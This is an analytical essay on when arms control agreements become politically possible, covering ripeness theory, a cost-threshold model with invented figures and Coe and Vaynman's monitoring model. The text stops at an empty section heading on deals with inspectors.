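# When Arms Control Agreements Become Politically Possible

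## What arms control agreements are and why they are rare

In arms control, states that might one day fight each other agree to limit weapons or military behaviour so that war becomes less likely, less destructive if it comes, or cheaper to prepare for. Some of the best-known agreements seemed unachievable to most informed people not long before leaders signed them. The usual example is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. Historians and political scientists still disagree about what changed in such cases, and the answer now matters to people who want governments to agree on limits for advanced AI.

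Arms control is any cooperation over military matters between "potential enemies in the interest of reducing the likelihood of war", making a war smaller and less violent, or lowering the cost of being ready for one. This standard definition comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, and Vaynman (2026) still uses it in *Enemies in Agreement*.

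According to the paper *The Future of Arms Control*, it is not clear that arms control has to reduce the level of armament. The Interim Agreement of 1972, for example, froze land-based missile launchers at the numbers the two superpowers already had, which were 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet, according to the Congressional Research Service's catalogue of treaties, *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025). Disarmament is a narrower idea, which means eliminating some military capability altogether.

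The words "potential enemies" were more controversial at the time. Jervis recalls in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that in the late 1950s an American who spoke of common interests with the Soviet Union risked sounding soft on communism. Schelling and Halperin went further, arguing that the two countries had common interests even in military policy, where most people saw the sharpest conflict. They reasoned that even if only one side can win a war, both can lose it, in that each would have preferred some other outcome to fighting.

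Other definitions from those years have mostly dropped out of use, and Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) collects several. Donald Brennan's is still useful because he defined the goal as reducing the hazards of existing arms policies by more than the risk the controls introduce. A government therefore has to weigh the danger that an agreement will go wrong against the danger of having no agreement.

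The 1961 definition covers a wide range of measures. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) nuclear warheads. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents for warfare. The Antarctic Treaty, in force since 1961, made Antarctica a demilitarised zone. The Hot Line Agreement of June 1963 gave Washington and Moscow a direct line for use in a crisis. It limited no weapons, but it counts as arms control because it makes an accidental war less likely.

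### The puzzle

Vaynman catalogued these agreements and found about 225, the earliest from 1713. That is fewer than one a year, and only somewhat more than the number of wars between states over the same period.

The figure includes terms that victors imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, and agreements between states on fairly good terms, so the number of bargains between equals who distrust each other must be smaller. It also presumably counts the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties, only once, the same as a deal between two neighbours. This makes the figure a poor guide to how much restraint results from agreements, though it is a fair guide to how often states reach them.

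The rarity of arms control agreements is puzzling because they can save both sides money without changing the balance between them. Suppose two rivals each buy 100 missiles a year. After ten years, each has a thousand more missiles and neither has gained on the other. If both had bought ten a year, the balance would be the same at a tenth of the price. The rivals need not be equals. If one would end up ahead by ten to six, they can write that ratio into the agreement and skip the race. Naval treaties between the world wars did something close to this. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) describes how the United States and Britain held Japan to a ratio of ten to six.

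Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that the rarity of arms control poses the same puzzle scholars have long seen in war. Fighting and arming both use up resources to reach a result that the parties could in principle have negotiated. Arming is more puzzling because it is constant and universal, while wars are rare. In 2016 it took about 2.2% of world output, or $2.7 trillion. Treaties could not have saved all of that, since states also arm against countries outside any given agreement, but saving even a modest share would justify a great deal of diplomacy.

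The National Institute for Public Policy in the United States (NIPP, 2026) disputes that there is a puzzle. It holds that hostile states arm to pursue hostile political goals and enter arms control talks to gain an advantage. If so, there is no mutual gain for an agreement to secure. Coe and Vaynman reply that a government that wants superiority should still want it as cheaply as possible, and that a treaty fixing its lead would cost less than an arms race. This is a good reply when both sides agree on who would win the race, but if each expects to win, no ratio of arms will satisfy both.

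Rivals may fail to limit their arms even when both see that they would gain from doing so. Each does well if both hold back, and better still if only the other does. Weapons programmes are often secret, and a state that mistakenly trusts its rival can end up worse off than if it had armed. Coe and Vaynman attribute this failure mainly to the difficulty of monitoring, because inspection close enough to expose cheating may also expose military secrets.

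### Verification and ratification

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. States do much of this from a distance, using satellites and other sensors, without needing anyone's permission. A treaty can add exchanges of data, notices when weapons move, and inspections on the ground. New START had all of these. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, and the two governments exchanged more than 19,700 notifications in roughly the first nine years. The Moscow Treaty of 2002, which also limited American and Russian strategic warheads, had no verification provisions.

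The Congressional Research Service notes that a determined cheater could probably hide some violations from any verification system, so negotiators aim to detect cheating on a scale that would matter militarily, and to deter it by making detection likely. Verification can also break down while a state keeps to the limits. Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 and did not restart. In January 2023 the US State Department said it could not certify that Russia was complying, because Russia was refusing inspections, but it judged that Russia had probably stayed under the warhead limit.

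Ratification is the act by which a state consents to be bound by a treaty. Signature normally comes first and commits a government to much less. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, a state that signs subject to ratification expresses willingness to continue the process and must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The UN Environment Programme explains that the interval gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires.

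A U.S. president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty, so 34 of the 100 senators can block a treaty that the other 66 support. Some agreements, such as the Hot Line Agreement, are executive agreements, which a president can conclude without a vote in Congress.

### Where an agreement can fail

When someone calls an agreement impossible, it helps to ask at what point they expect it to fail.

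Rivals may never open talks. Nuclear arms control among the largest powers was stuck at roughly this stage in December 2026. New START had expired in February, leaving no bilateral limit on American and Russian strategic weapons. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a successor. Ten months after the treaty expired, the United States was still not negotiating with Russia or China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The leaders of the three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. These countries have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters with Britain and France for well over a decade, and it has produced no limits.

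Work on a treaty can be under way even when there are no formal talks. For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators, diplomats and other experts and found that most treaties had years of work behind them, sometimes decades, before negotiations officially began. People had already drafted definitions and thought through verification, and were waiting for political conditions that would allow negotiations. Bennett chose ten treaties for close study partly for their record of ratification and compliance, so the study does not show how much groundwork lay behind treaties that nobody signed.

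Talks can also end before governments agree on a treaty. In 1997 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed on a framework for START III, a treaty that would limit each side to between 2,000 and 2,500 strategic warheads. Several rounds of discussion followed, but the two governments had not resolved their differences when Clinton left office, and George W. Bush did not resume the talks.

Ratification is another obstacle. SALT II, a treaty on strategic launchers and bombers, took seven years to negotiate, and President Carter withdrew it from Senate consideration shortly after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, lost a Senate vote in 1999 by 48 to 51. The US Senate and the Russian parliament both approved START II, but the Russian law made its entry into force depend on American approval of related missile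 defence agreements, which no president ever sent to the Senate.

A treaty in force can still fail because a party breaks its rules. The State Department reported that Russia held more equipment on its northern and southern flanks than the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe allowed. But compliance is usually partial, and under the same treaty states removed or destroyed more than 50,000 pieces of military equipment.

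Finally, a state can leave an agreement. In December 2001 the United States gave notice that it would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had restricted missile defences for almost thirty years, and the withdrawal took effect six months later.

Someone who calls an arms control agreement impossible may be right about one stage of the process and wrong about the others. By May 2025, 187 states had signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and 178 had ratified it. It still could not take effect, because all 44 states named in the treaty must ratify it first and only 35 of them had.

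The agreements that matter most to the question of timing have had very mixed careers:

| Signed | Agreement | Subject | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Hague declaration on balloons | Dropping explosives from the air | Lapsed after five years |
| 1922 | Washington Naval Treaty | Battleships and Pacific bases | Expired in 1936 |
| 1959 | Antarctic Treaty | Military activity in Antarctica | In force |
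| 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | In force |
| 1967 | Outer Space Treaty | Nuclear and other mass-destruction weapons in space | In force |
| 1968 | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Spread of nuclear weapons | In force |
| 1972 | Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | In force |
| 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Missile defences | US withdrew in 2002 |
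| 1979 | SALT II | Strategic launchers and bombers | Never in force |
| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range | Lapsed in 2019 |
| 1995 | Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons | Lasers designed to blind | In force |
| 1996 | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | All nuclear explosions | Not in force |
| 2010 | New START | Strategic warheads and launchers | Expired in 2026 |

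### What "feasible" means

An arms control agreement is feasible if there are terms that every state whose consent is needed would sign, ratify and keep rather than have no agreement. All three are necessary. SALT II probably was not feasible as it stood at the end of 1979, even though both governments had signed it.

Whether an agreement is possible also depends largely on whose consent it needs. New START needed only the United States and Russia. The US government now wants China in any successor, but China turned down an earlier invitation on the ground that its arsenal was far smaller than theirs. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines was feasible because its sponsors did not need every major military power to join. More than 120 states signed it, but several major powers, including the United States, stayed out and are not bound by it.

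Whether an agreement is feasible also depends on when it is proposed. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that countries allow one another's unarmed observation aircraft to fly over their territory, and the Soviet Union rejected this as espionage. President George H. W. Bush revived the proposal in 1989, and 24 countries signed a treaty based on it in 1992.

An arms control agreement can be politically possible without being desirable. Two governments might agree on limits that suit them both but leave a third country more exposed. Conversely, many people think abolishing nuclear weapons would be very good, and a treaty banning them has been in force since 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

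An agreement can be feasible but unlikely. Negotiators may miss acceptable terms because they bluff about what they would accept, or because the opportunity passes before officials have done the technical work. It is therefore much easier to call an agreement feasible in hindsight than in advance. A treaty that states signed, ratified and kept must have been feasible. When there is no treaty, outside observers cannot tell whether acceptable terms never existed or existed but were never reached.

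There are four main explanations of what makes an arms control agreement feasible, and more than one may apply to the same treaty. The first is that leaders on both sides agree once they expect to be worse off without a deal than with one. The second is that rivals can agree only on limits that each can monitor without learning enough to endanger the other. The third is that a new leader or domestic upheaval in one country unsettles its rivals' expectations and makes them willing to try a deal they would have dismissed before. The fourth is that a state accepts limits when its rival has, or credibly threatens to build, forces that would leave the state worse off without an agreement.

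## The view that agreement comes when inaction costs more than a deal

On this view, workable terms may exist for years, but leaders accept them only once they judge that carrying on as before would be worse. The fullest version of this argument comes from research on how wars end, where it is called ripeness.

### Ripeness

The political scientist I. William Zartman (2000), in *Ripeness*, explains the success of negotiations by their timing. He argues that parties settle when they cannot get what they want by their own efforts and the attempt has become painful. They then take up proposals that have usually "been in the air for a long time". Most writers focus instead on the substance of the proposals, and suppose that the parties settle once someone finds the right compromise. The two accounts are compatible, but if Zartman is right, even a very good proposal will not be accepted before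 the parties are ready for it.

Zartman defines a conflict as ripe when both parties believe they are in a hurting stalemate and both see a possible way out. A hurting stalemate is a deadlock that neither can escape by escalating and that is painful to both, though not necessarily equally or for the same reasons. To see a way out, each party only has to believe that negotiators could find a solution, even if it has no particular one in mind, and that the other side believes this too and is willing to look.

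Zartman compares the stalemate to a plateau, with no relief in sight, and a catastrophe to a precipice, where things suddenly get much worse. An impending, recent or narrowly avoided catastrophe gives the parties a deadline or a lesson, which helps them see that they are stuck. But a conflict can be ripe for negotiation without a catastrophe.

He also uses game theory to describe the change. A conflict ripens when leaders stop believing they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by fighting on whatever the other does, and start believing they are in a game of chicken, where the worst result for each side is that both keep fighting.

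The war in El Salvador is one of his clearest cases. In November 1989 the guerrillas launched their largest offensive and fought their way into the capital, but failed to bring down the government. Alvaro de Soto, who mediated for the United Nations, thought the offensive showed the guerrillas that they could not set off a popular uprising and showed the country's elites that the army could not protect them. In his judgement, no one could seriously imagine a negotiation before then.

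A hurting stalemate exists when, and only when, leaders believe they are stuck, however strong or weak the evidence. People usually respond to evidence, but how they will respond is hard to predict. Bar Simon Tov points out that leaders learned from the 1973 war what they had not learned from four Arab-Israeli wars between 1948 and 1970. The reason might be the higher cost in 1973, more sensitive leaders, the indecisive result or Henry Kissinger's energy as a mediator, and Bar Simon Tov does not claim to know which. He concludes that pain changes policy only if leaders learn from it.

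Zartman claims only that ripeness is necessary for serious talks to begin. The parties or a mediator still have to seize the moment, and the talks may still fail. To reach a settlement, negotiators have to offer the parties a future attractive enough to keep them working toward one, which Zartman calls a mutually enticing opportunity. He expects a settlement based on pain alone to be unstable, and gives the 1994 cease-fire in Karabakh as an example. *Breaks in the Storm*, a dissertation on mediation between states, also distinguishes the conditions that start mediation from those that reduce the conflict. The distinction matters for arms control because two governments can be ready to talk and still have no treaty that both would ratify.

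### Readiness, and the conditions Haass adds

Zartman treats the two adversaries as a unit, which is either ripe or not. In *Whither Ripeness Theory?*, the social psychologist Dean Pruitt (2005) instead gave each party its own degree of readiness, which depends on how much it wants to end the conflict and how optimistic it is that negotiation will work. A party wants to end a conflict more when it is losing, or at least not winning, and when the costs or risks become intolerable. Pressure from powerful outsiders can add to its readiness.

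Two parties can therefore enter negotiations for different reasons and at different speeds. Gunter (2011) explains in *The Combined Ripeness Model* that high optimism can also make up for weak motivation. Gunter repeats Pruitt's example of the Paris talks on Vietnam, which the United States entered to escape a painful stalemate and North Vietnam entered because it saw an attractive opportunity.

Optimism is rare between enemies. Pruitt (2015), in *Prenegotiation Development of Optimism in Intractable Conflict*, traced how it grew before the Oslo agreement between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, the end of apartheid and the Good Friday Agreement in Northern Ireland. In all three cases it came mainly from secret contacts. Norwegians hosted five meetings over about four months between Israeli academics and Palestinian officials before Israel was confident enough to send diplomats.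 An executive of a British mining company hosted similar meetings between white South African academics and the African National Congress for three years. In Northern Ireland the two sides did not meet but passed messages through two intermediaries over about nine years.

Each pair of adversaries also had at least one other secret channel, which carried much the same message and so made it more believable. Pruitt studied only conflicts that ended in negotiation, so the cases cannot show how often such contacts fail to lead to negotiation.

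Richard Haass, an American foreign policy specialist, gave more weight to politics and procedure. He set out four conditions in *Conflicts Unending* (1990). The parties must share a sense that an accord is desirable. Their leaders must be strong enough to sustain a compromise or too weak to avoid one. The parties also need a formula that gives everyone something and a diplomatic process that everyone accepts.

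Haass used a shorter version of this list in The Korea Times (2007), a few weeks before a conference near Washington on the Israeli-Arab conflict. He judged the conflict "not even close to being ripe" and warned that ignoring this would bring failure or worse. Zartman once had a condition about leadership too, that each side have a spokesman who can deliver its compliance. He later dropped it from his definition because it concerns how a party is organised rather than what it perceives, but he still thinks productive talks need it. Such a spokesman is even more necessary for a treaty that a legislature must approve.

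In *Ripeness and Readiness Theories in International Conflict Resolution*, Cantekin suggests assessing each party's readiness before asking whether the pair is ripe. That order suits arms control, since each government has to decide for itself whether it would be better off with the treaty.

### From wars to arms races

Almost all the cases behind these theories are wars, insurgencies or other violent conflicts. An arms race, by contrast, may kill nobody for decades, and its burden is mostly the spending and the risk of a disaster that has not happened.

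Zartman's theory can accommodate this, up to a point. He notes that South Africa's negotiators in the early 1990s acted on a catastrophe they saw coming rather than on casualties they were already suffering. In *Timing Mediation Initiatives*, Zartman and de Soto (2010) go further and include the example of the ozone layer, where nobody was at war and the harm was mostly still to come. In January 1985, two months before governments adopted a convention to protect it, the American representative warned that the margin between complacency and catastrophe was "too small for comfort".

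However, Zartman also says that leaders are more likely to perceive a painful stalemate when there is more objective evidence of one, and that such evidence tends to come late. He knew of few if any studies of early settlements. This is a serious problem for applying the theory to weapons, because risk produces little evidence. If the chance of a nuclear war is 2% a year, the chance of getting through the next ten years without one is still more than 80%. Leaders who get through them may conclude that the danger was never large.

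A stalemate is also harder to recognise in an arms race than in a war. Armies discover a deadlock when their attacks fail. The closest equivalent in an arms race is a build-up that the rival matches, but a government can always keep building and hope that its rival gives up first.

Some governments have entered talks without having tired of their own weapons programmes. Carde (1984), in *Counterforce Deadlock*, a paper for the US Army War College, reviewed the strategic weapons talks of the 1970s and found that the motive was to cap the other side's forces. A government can want that while being content with its own build-up, so this motive does not fit the idea of a hurting stalemate well.

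Mediators also play a much smaller part. Zartman describes how an outside power can create a stalemate, as NATO did by bombing Serb positions in Bosnia in 1995. No outsider could have done that to the United States and the Soviet Union. Zartman's idea of a way out, the belief that the other side also wants a solution, carries over best. An article in The New York Review of Books, written as talks in Vienna on conventional forces entered their second session, drew a similar lesson from the postwar record. It argued that negotiating on major arms questions is a waste of time unless both leaders are determined to reach the same goal and tell their officials to find a solution.

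Bonin (2015) writes that political science still lacks a strong theory of why rivals accept limits on their own forces. The traditional answer, from deterrence theory, is that limits preserve a stable balance and spare both sides an expensive and destabilising competition. These are the same costs of risk and spending, and it helps to add them together.

### The cost threshold

An agreement is feasible only if every state whose consent it needs expects to be worse off without an agreement than under one. Without a deal, a state pays for its weapons and bears the risk of disaster. Under a deal, it still pays for the weapons it keeps and bears whatever risk of disaster remains. It may also give up an advantage, expose secrets to inspectors, miss some cheating and face opposition at home.

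Let *p* be the yearly chance of a disaster and *D* its cost. Let *r* be the share of the danger that the deal removes, *S* the yearly saving on arms and *K* the deal's other yearly costs. The state is better off with the deal if *S* + *rpD* > *K*, or equivalently if *p* > (*K* − *S*) / (*rD*). If the savings exceed the other costs, the state should sign even if there is no danger.

Take two invented states, A and B. A disaster would cost each of them 1,000, and a deal would halve the chance of one.

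| Yearly cost | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Arms spending without a deal | 30 | 20 |
| Arms spending with a deal | 15 | 10 |
| Other costs of the deal | 20 | 32 |
| Expected loss from disaster without a deal | 1,000*p* | 1,000*p* |
| Expected loss from disaster with a deal | 500*p* | 500*p* |
| The state accepts if *p* is above | 1% | 4.4% |

A expects to lose 30 + 1,000*p* a year without a deal and 35 + 500*p* with one, so it prefers the deal when *p* is above 1%. B expects to lose 20 + 1,000*p* without a deal and 42 + 500*p* with one, so it prefers the deal only when *p* is above 4.4%. When *p* is between 1% and 4.4%, only A wants a treaty, so the two do not reach one.

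Agreement therefore has to wait for the more reluctant state. Suppose *p* starts at 1% and rises by half a percentage point a year. A is willing to agree almost at once, but B holds out for nearly seven years. By then, the chance that the disaster has already happened is about one in six. Each additional state whose consent the treaty needs adds another threshold, and *p* must reach the highest one before the treaty can take effect. This is part of the reason the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has not entered into force.

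Now suppose that exposure to inspectors accounts for 20 of the 32 in B's other costs, and that a better method of monitoring cuts this to 5. B's other costs fall to 17, and its threshold falls from 4.4% to 1.4%. With the danger rising as before, B would sign within the first year, because the lower costs make it willing to sign at a level of danger that was previously too low.

Alternatively, A could pay B. If *p* is 3%, the deal is worth 10 a year to A and costs B a net 7, so A could give B 8 and both would gain. With such payments, a deal becomes possible once *p* passes 2.7%. In the 1970s a mediator paid instead, when Kissinger offered US aid to help bring about a second Israeli withdrawal in Sinai.

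The thresholds also depend heavily on how much danger the deal removes. If it removed a quarter instead of half, they would double, to 2% for A and 8.8% for B. So a weak treaty is easier to agree on than a strong one only if its costs shrink along with its benefits. A deal could also save money while making war more likely. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Disarmament in History and at Present* notes that the classic aims of arms control often conflict. If a deal raises the risk of war, a greater danger becomes a reason to refuse it.

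Nobody knows *p*. Nelson, in *From Risk Reduction to Uncertainty Management*, separates risk from uncertainty and studies how uncertainty affects arms control negotiations. The usual advice to negotiators is to reduce risk by limiting an agreement's scope, scale and duration. But when no one can reliably estimate the odds of a disaster, two governments facing the same danger may reach very different figures. If A thinks *p* is 6% and B thinks it is 2%, they will not agree, though both would sign if both believed it was 5%. The example illustrates Zartman's point about perception. Evidence that raises B's estimate could make a treaty possible even though the danger itself has not changed.

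All the rival explanations fit this inequality too. Better monitoring lowers the cost of exposure. A new leader may face less opposition at home, or care less about the advantage the state would give up under a treaty. A stronger rival makes having no treaty look worse. The inequality therefore does not by itself favour the view that inaction became too costly. That view also requires that agreements come mainly because the cost of inaction rises, rather than because the cost of a deal falls. In the example, either change leads B to sign. Even when a deal would cost a state less than inaction, the state may hold out for better terms.

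### Whether ripeness is a tautology

The best-known objection to ripeness is that it explains nothing, because the moment is judged ripe or unripe only by whether talks succeed. Zartman lists Roy Licklider, Barbara Walter and Marieke Kleiboer among those who have made this objection. In *Ripeness of Conflict* (1994), Kleiboer compared the versions of Zartman, Haass and Stephen Stedman, found the notion problematic and proposed replacing it with "willingness".

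Zartman answers that his critics confuse ripeness with its results. A researcher can look for signs of ripeness, such as leaders' expressions of pain and figures for casualties and costs, without knowing whether talks followed. He thinks the concept of willingness keeps the part of ripeness about perception but drops the stalemate that explains why parties become willing.

This makes the definition non-circular, but its use can still be circular, because those who write case studies normally know how the conflict ended and can easily find a painful deadlock just before the talks. Zartman also concedes that the theory does not indicate when parties will switch from trying to break out of a stalemate to giving in. In *When Can Conflicts Be Resolved?*, O'Kane (2006) tests Zartman's propositions on Northern Ireland and finds both the theory and the information it needs too subjective to support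 claims of prediction.

Schrodt, Yilmaz and Gerner (2003), in *Evaluating “Ripeness” and “Hurting Stalemate” in Mediated International Conflicts*, tried to measure the signs directly. They used a computer program to sort news agency reports on four conflicts (Israeli-Palestinian, Israeli-Lebanese, Balkan and West African) into monthly counts of hostile acts, cooperation and negotiation. If hurting stalemates lead to talks, and talks relieve them, the measure should be high before negotiations and low some time afterwards.

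When Schrodt and colleagues tested the Israeli-Palestinian case, the amount of conflict did not fit this pattern. It was high before negotiations and stayed high. The change in conflict fit better. They measured it by comparing total hostile acts over six months with the six-month total from eight months earlier. In the Balkans and Lebanon, negotiations tended to come as this measure rose. In the Israeli-Palestinian case they came about a year after the rise, and in West Africa slightly before it. In all four conflicts the measure fell in the year or so after negotiations.

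The same calculation for cooperation, however, gave almost the same pattern in three of the four conflicts. The most likely reason is that news agencies lose interest once the shooting stops and report less of everything. Schrodt and colleagues call the result "a mixed success". If the finding about change holds for arms races, a military budget that has been high for thirty years may do less to bring about talks than one that has just risen sharply. This is a guess based on four violent conflicts, and an arms race produces few events for a program to count.

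The cost threshold is open to the same charge of circularity. If researchers infer a government's costs from its decision to sign, every treaty will appear to have been worth signing. They can test the theory only if they estimate those costs from evidence that predates the decision. Because the theory states a necessary condition, the strongest evidence against it would be a treaty that governments signed and kept even though, on the evidence of the time, at least one of them expected to do better without it. A failed negotiation is much weaker evidence, since governments can fail to reach a deal that all of them would have accepted.

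### When pain hardens resistance

Greater pain does not always make people more willing to negotiate, and Zartman discusses several reasons why. Few people give up at the first setback. Pressure also makes the opponent look worse, which seems to justify holding out. For those he calls true believers, suffering can confirm that the cause is worth the sacrifice. During the hostage crisis that began in 1979, American officials expected pressure to make Iran negotiate. Iran's leaders were waiting for the United States to admit its errors, and they took pressure as proof that it had not done so.

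Gunter summarises Christopher Mitchell's account of a related mechanism, entrapment. Leaders come to treat past losses as investments that only victory can justify, so they see more reason to continue as their losses grow. Arms programmes are probably prone to this, because a government that has spent ten years and a great deal of money on a weapon will not want to trade it away just as it becomes usable.

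In the example above, each extra percentage point of danger makes the deal worth 5 more a year to B. Suppose the fear behind that extra point also makes concessions to A more unpopular at home, which reduces the deal's value to B's government by 5. The two effects then cancel, and B is no closer to signing at 10% than at 2%. If the political effect is larger, B moves further from signing as the danger grows.

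Zartman replies that such cases take longer but are not hopeless, since even true believers "must eat too". He also mentions another remedy, contrition by one side. The United States did this to recover the crew of the *Pueblo*, a ship that North Korea had seized, but diplomats usually cite the episode as an oddity rather than a model. Patience is less reassuring for arms races than for wars, because fighting eventually exhausts people, while a rich country can afford an arms race for a very long time, and disaster may come first.

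More pain therefore brings agreement closer only if it raises the expected harm from inaction by more than it raises the harm from compromise, and whether it does will vary between governments. Leaders who blame the arms race itself for the danger are likely to respond differently from those who blame only the rival.

### "Not ripe" as an excuse

Zartman cites earlier writers who warned that officials can use ripeness as an excuse for doing nothing by saying that the time has not come, and he agrees that this is a misuse. Zartman and de Soto write that the absence of ripeness is "not a valid reason for inaction". Chester Crocker, the American diplomat who mediated over Namibia and Angola for much of the 1980s, used the idea to identify obstacles and manage the problem until a solution became possible.

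One option in the meantime is to prepare for a deal by keeping a channel open, separating the issues that negotiators can resolve from those they cannot, and floating ideas without getting stuck in details. In arms control, this preparation takes the form of the years of technical work that Bennett found behind most treaties. Haass also recommends aiming lower, arguing that mediators with more modest goals often accomplish more. Confidence-building measures can prepare the way for something larger.

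The other is to ripen the conflict, which is more dangerous. If leaders settle only when they are in pain, someone who wants a settlement has a reason to increase the pain. Zartman admits that the ripe moment then becomes "the godchild of brinkmanship". He also accepts that his theory makes preventive diplomacy look unpromising, since ripeness is hard to achieve that early.

The cost threshold gives a less gloomy answer, because a deal can become more attractive without the danger rising. Suppose *p* is 3%, so A is willing to sign and B is not. If the danger rises to just over 4.4%, B will sign, and the treaty will leave a yearly risk of about 2.2%. If negotiators instead reduce B's exposure to inspectors, B will sign at 3%, and the remaining risk will be 1.5%. The second route avoids the extra danger and leaves less risk afterward. *Ripeness revisited* (Zartman, 2007) gives some support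 for putting effort into that route. Zartman writes that a stalemate results from outside circumstances, whereas the parties and their mediator have to invent the way out.

People who make the judgement in good faith can also be wrong. Carde's paper of May 1984 records that the collapse of three sets of talks the previous December had brought arms control negotiations "to a complete stop". *Arms Control With and Without Agreements*, an essay preserved in CIA files, observed that the United States had ratified no nuclear agreement for more than a decade and that Moscow had given little sign that it could do so soon. The essay proposed arms control without agreements as a complement to the traditional kind. Both were reasonable readings of the diplomacy, but the superpowers signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, so a halt in talks appears to be weak evidence about what will be possible three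 or four years later.

### What an observer could record beforehand

Zartman and de Soto give mediators a checklist of signs to look for in a war. Most of them have a rough equivalent in an arms race:

| Question | Evidence in a war | Equivalent in an arms race |
|---|---|---|
| Has escalation failed? | A major offensive changes nothing | The rival matches a build-up and the balance stays the same |
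| Do the costs hurt? | Losses exceed what leaders said they would accept | Weapons budgets exceed official plans, or crowd out civilian spending |
| Do leaders expect worse? | Officials speak of exhaustion or coming catastrophe | Officials publish or leak higher estimates of the risk of war or accident |
| Are supporters tiring? | Allies or business groups press for talks | Allies refuse to host weapons, or legislators refuse to fund them |
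| Do leaders see a way out? | A party drops a precondition or exchanges prisoners | A party drops a precondition, pauses tests or joins technical work on inspection |

None of these signs is reliable alone. A side may declare a unilateral cease-fire to open talks or to gain time to rearm, and a state could pause weapons tests simply because it has finished a series. Leaders considering compromise often hide the idea, float it through a newspaper or contradict it the next day to avoid looking weak. Zartman and de Soto concede that the decisive change may exist only in a decision-maker's mind. The secret channels that Pruitt thinks so important usually come to light only later, in memoirs and archives.

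A useful record would therefore cover each state separately and date from before the talks. It would include what each government expects to spend with and without limits, how likely it thinks a disaster is, and how much of that danger it thinks the proposed treaty would remove. It would also include each government's objections to the treaty and whether they concern inspectors, lost advantage or trouble at home. An observer could then identify the most reluctant state and predict what would have to change for it to sign. If that state signed without any such change, the prediction would have failed.

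## The view that monitoring decides which deals are possible

Although a government has no sure way to prove its intentions, it can prove what weapons it has by letting its rival inspect them, so fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why treaties are rare. Coe and Vaynman argue that governments often refuse inspections because inspectors might also learn military secrets, a problem they call the transparency-security trade-off.

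### How the model works

Their model has two states that are dividing something both want, such as territory or influence. State A monitors and state B may arm. In each period they move in this order:

1. A either acts against B or offers it a share of what they are disputing. Acting could mean an invasion, limited strikes, sanctions or a matching build-up, and it ends the game in a costly conflict.
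2. B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejecting it also ends the game in conflict.
3. If B accepts, it chooses whether to pay for an attempt to arm. If the attempt succeeds, A learns of it at once and has to make better offers from then on. If it fails, B can pay to try again.
4. Before the next period, A may detect a failed attempt. It is more likely to do so if B is open to monitoring.

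Without a deal, B arms, and A either tolerates this, uses force, or arms too. B also stays closed, even though A knows B is arming, because openness would weaken B in a conflict. Under a deal, B does not arm, and A gives B a larger share than it otherwise would. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends.

Coe and Vaynman also worked out a version in which both states can arm and monitor. The results are similar, and a trade-off that is too severe for either state prevents a deal.

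### Deals without inspectors

Sometimes A can see enough with satellites, spies and intercepted messages. A deal without inspectors is possible if, and only if,

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Discount factor: what a benefit next period is worth compared with the same benefit now | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one attempt to arm succeeds | 0.1 |
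| τ | Chance that A detects a failed attempt without B's help | 0.1 |
| *S* | Surplus: what the two states together save by avoiding arming and conflict | 1 |
| *W* | What B can expect once it has armed | *W* − *V* = 5 |
| *V* | What B can expect if the deal ends before it has armed | (as above) |
| *k* | Cost to B of one attempt | 0.2 |

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which is 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 − 0.2, or 0.25. The left-hand side is the penalty B can expect. The most A can offer B for complying is the whole surplus, which B loses if the attempt succeeds, since everyone then knows, or if it fails and A notices. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) × 1, or 0.171. This is less than 0.25, so B would cheat, and A will not agree to the deal.

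The deal holds once detection reaches about 20%. That rate is enough because B usually has to cheat more than once before it succeeds. At 10% detection, a persistent cheater has a 53% chance of arming before A catches it. At 20%, the chance falls to 36%.

The share of failed attempts A must detect depends heavily on the weapon. If the chance that an attempt succeeds doubled to 0.2 and nothing else changed, A would have to detect 72% of failed attempts. A country with an advanced nuclear industry therefore needs closer monitoring than one without. So does a complete ban on warheads compared with a limit of a hundred, because a few secret warheads would upset the balance more under a ban.

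A larger surplus also helps. With the gain from cheating held at 5, a surplus of about 1.5 would make the deal hold even at 10% detection. The surplus is what the two states lose by having no deal, so a large enough loss from inaction can make up for poor monitoring. If the extra loss falls on B alone, however, B also has more to gain by arming, and the surplus would have to reach almost 2.

### Deals with inspectors

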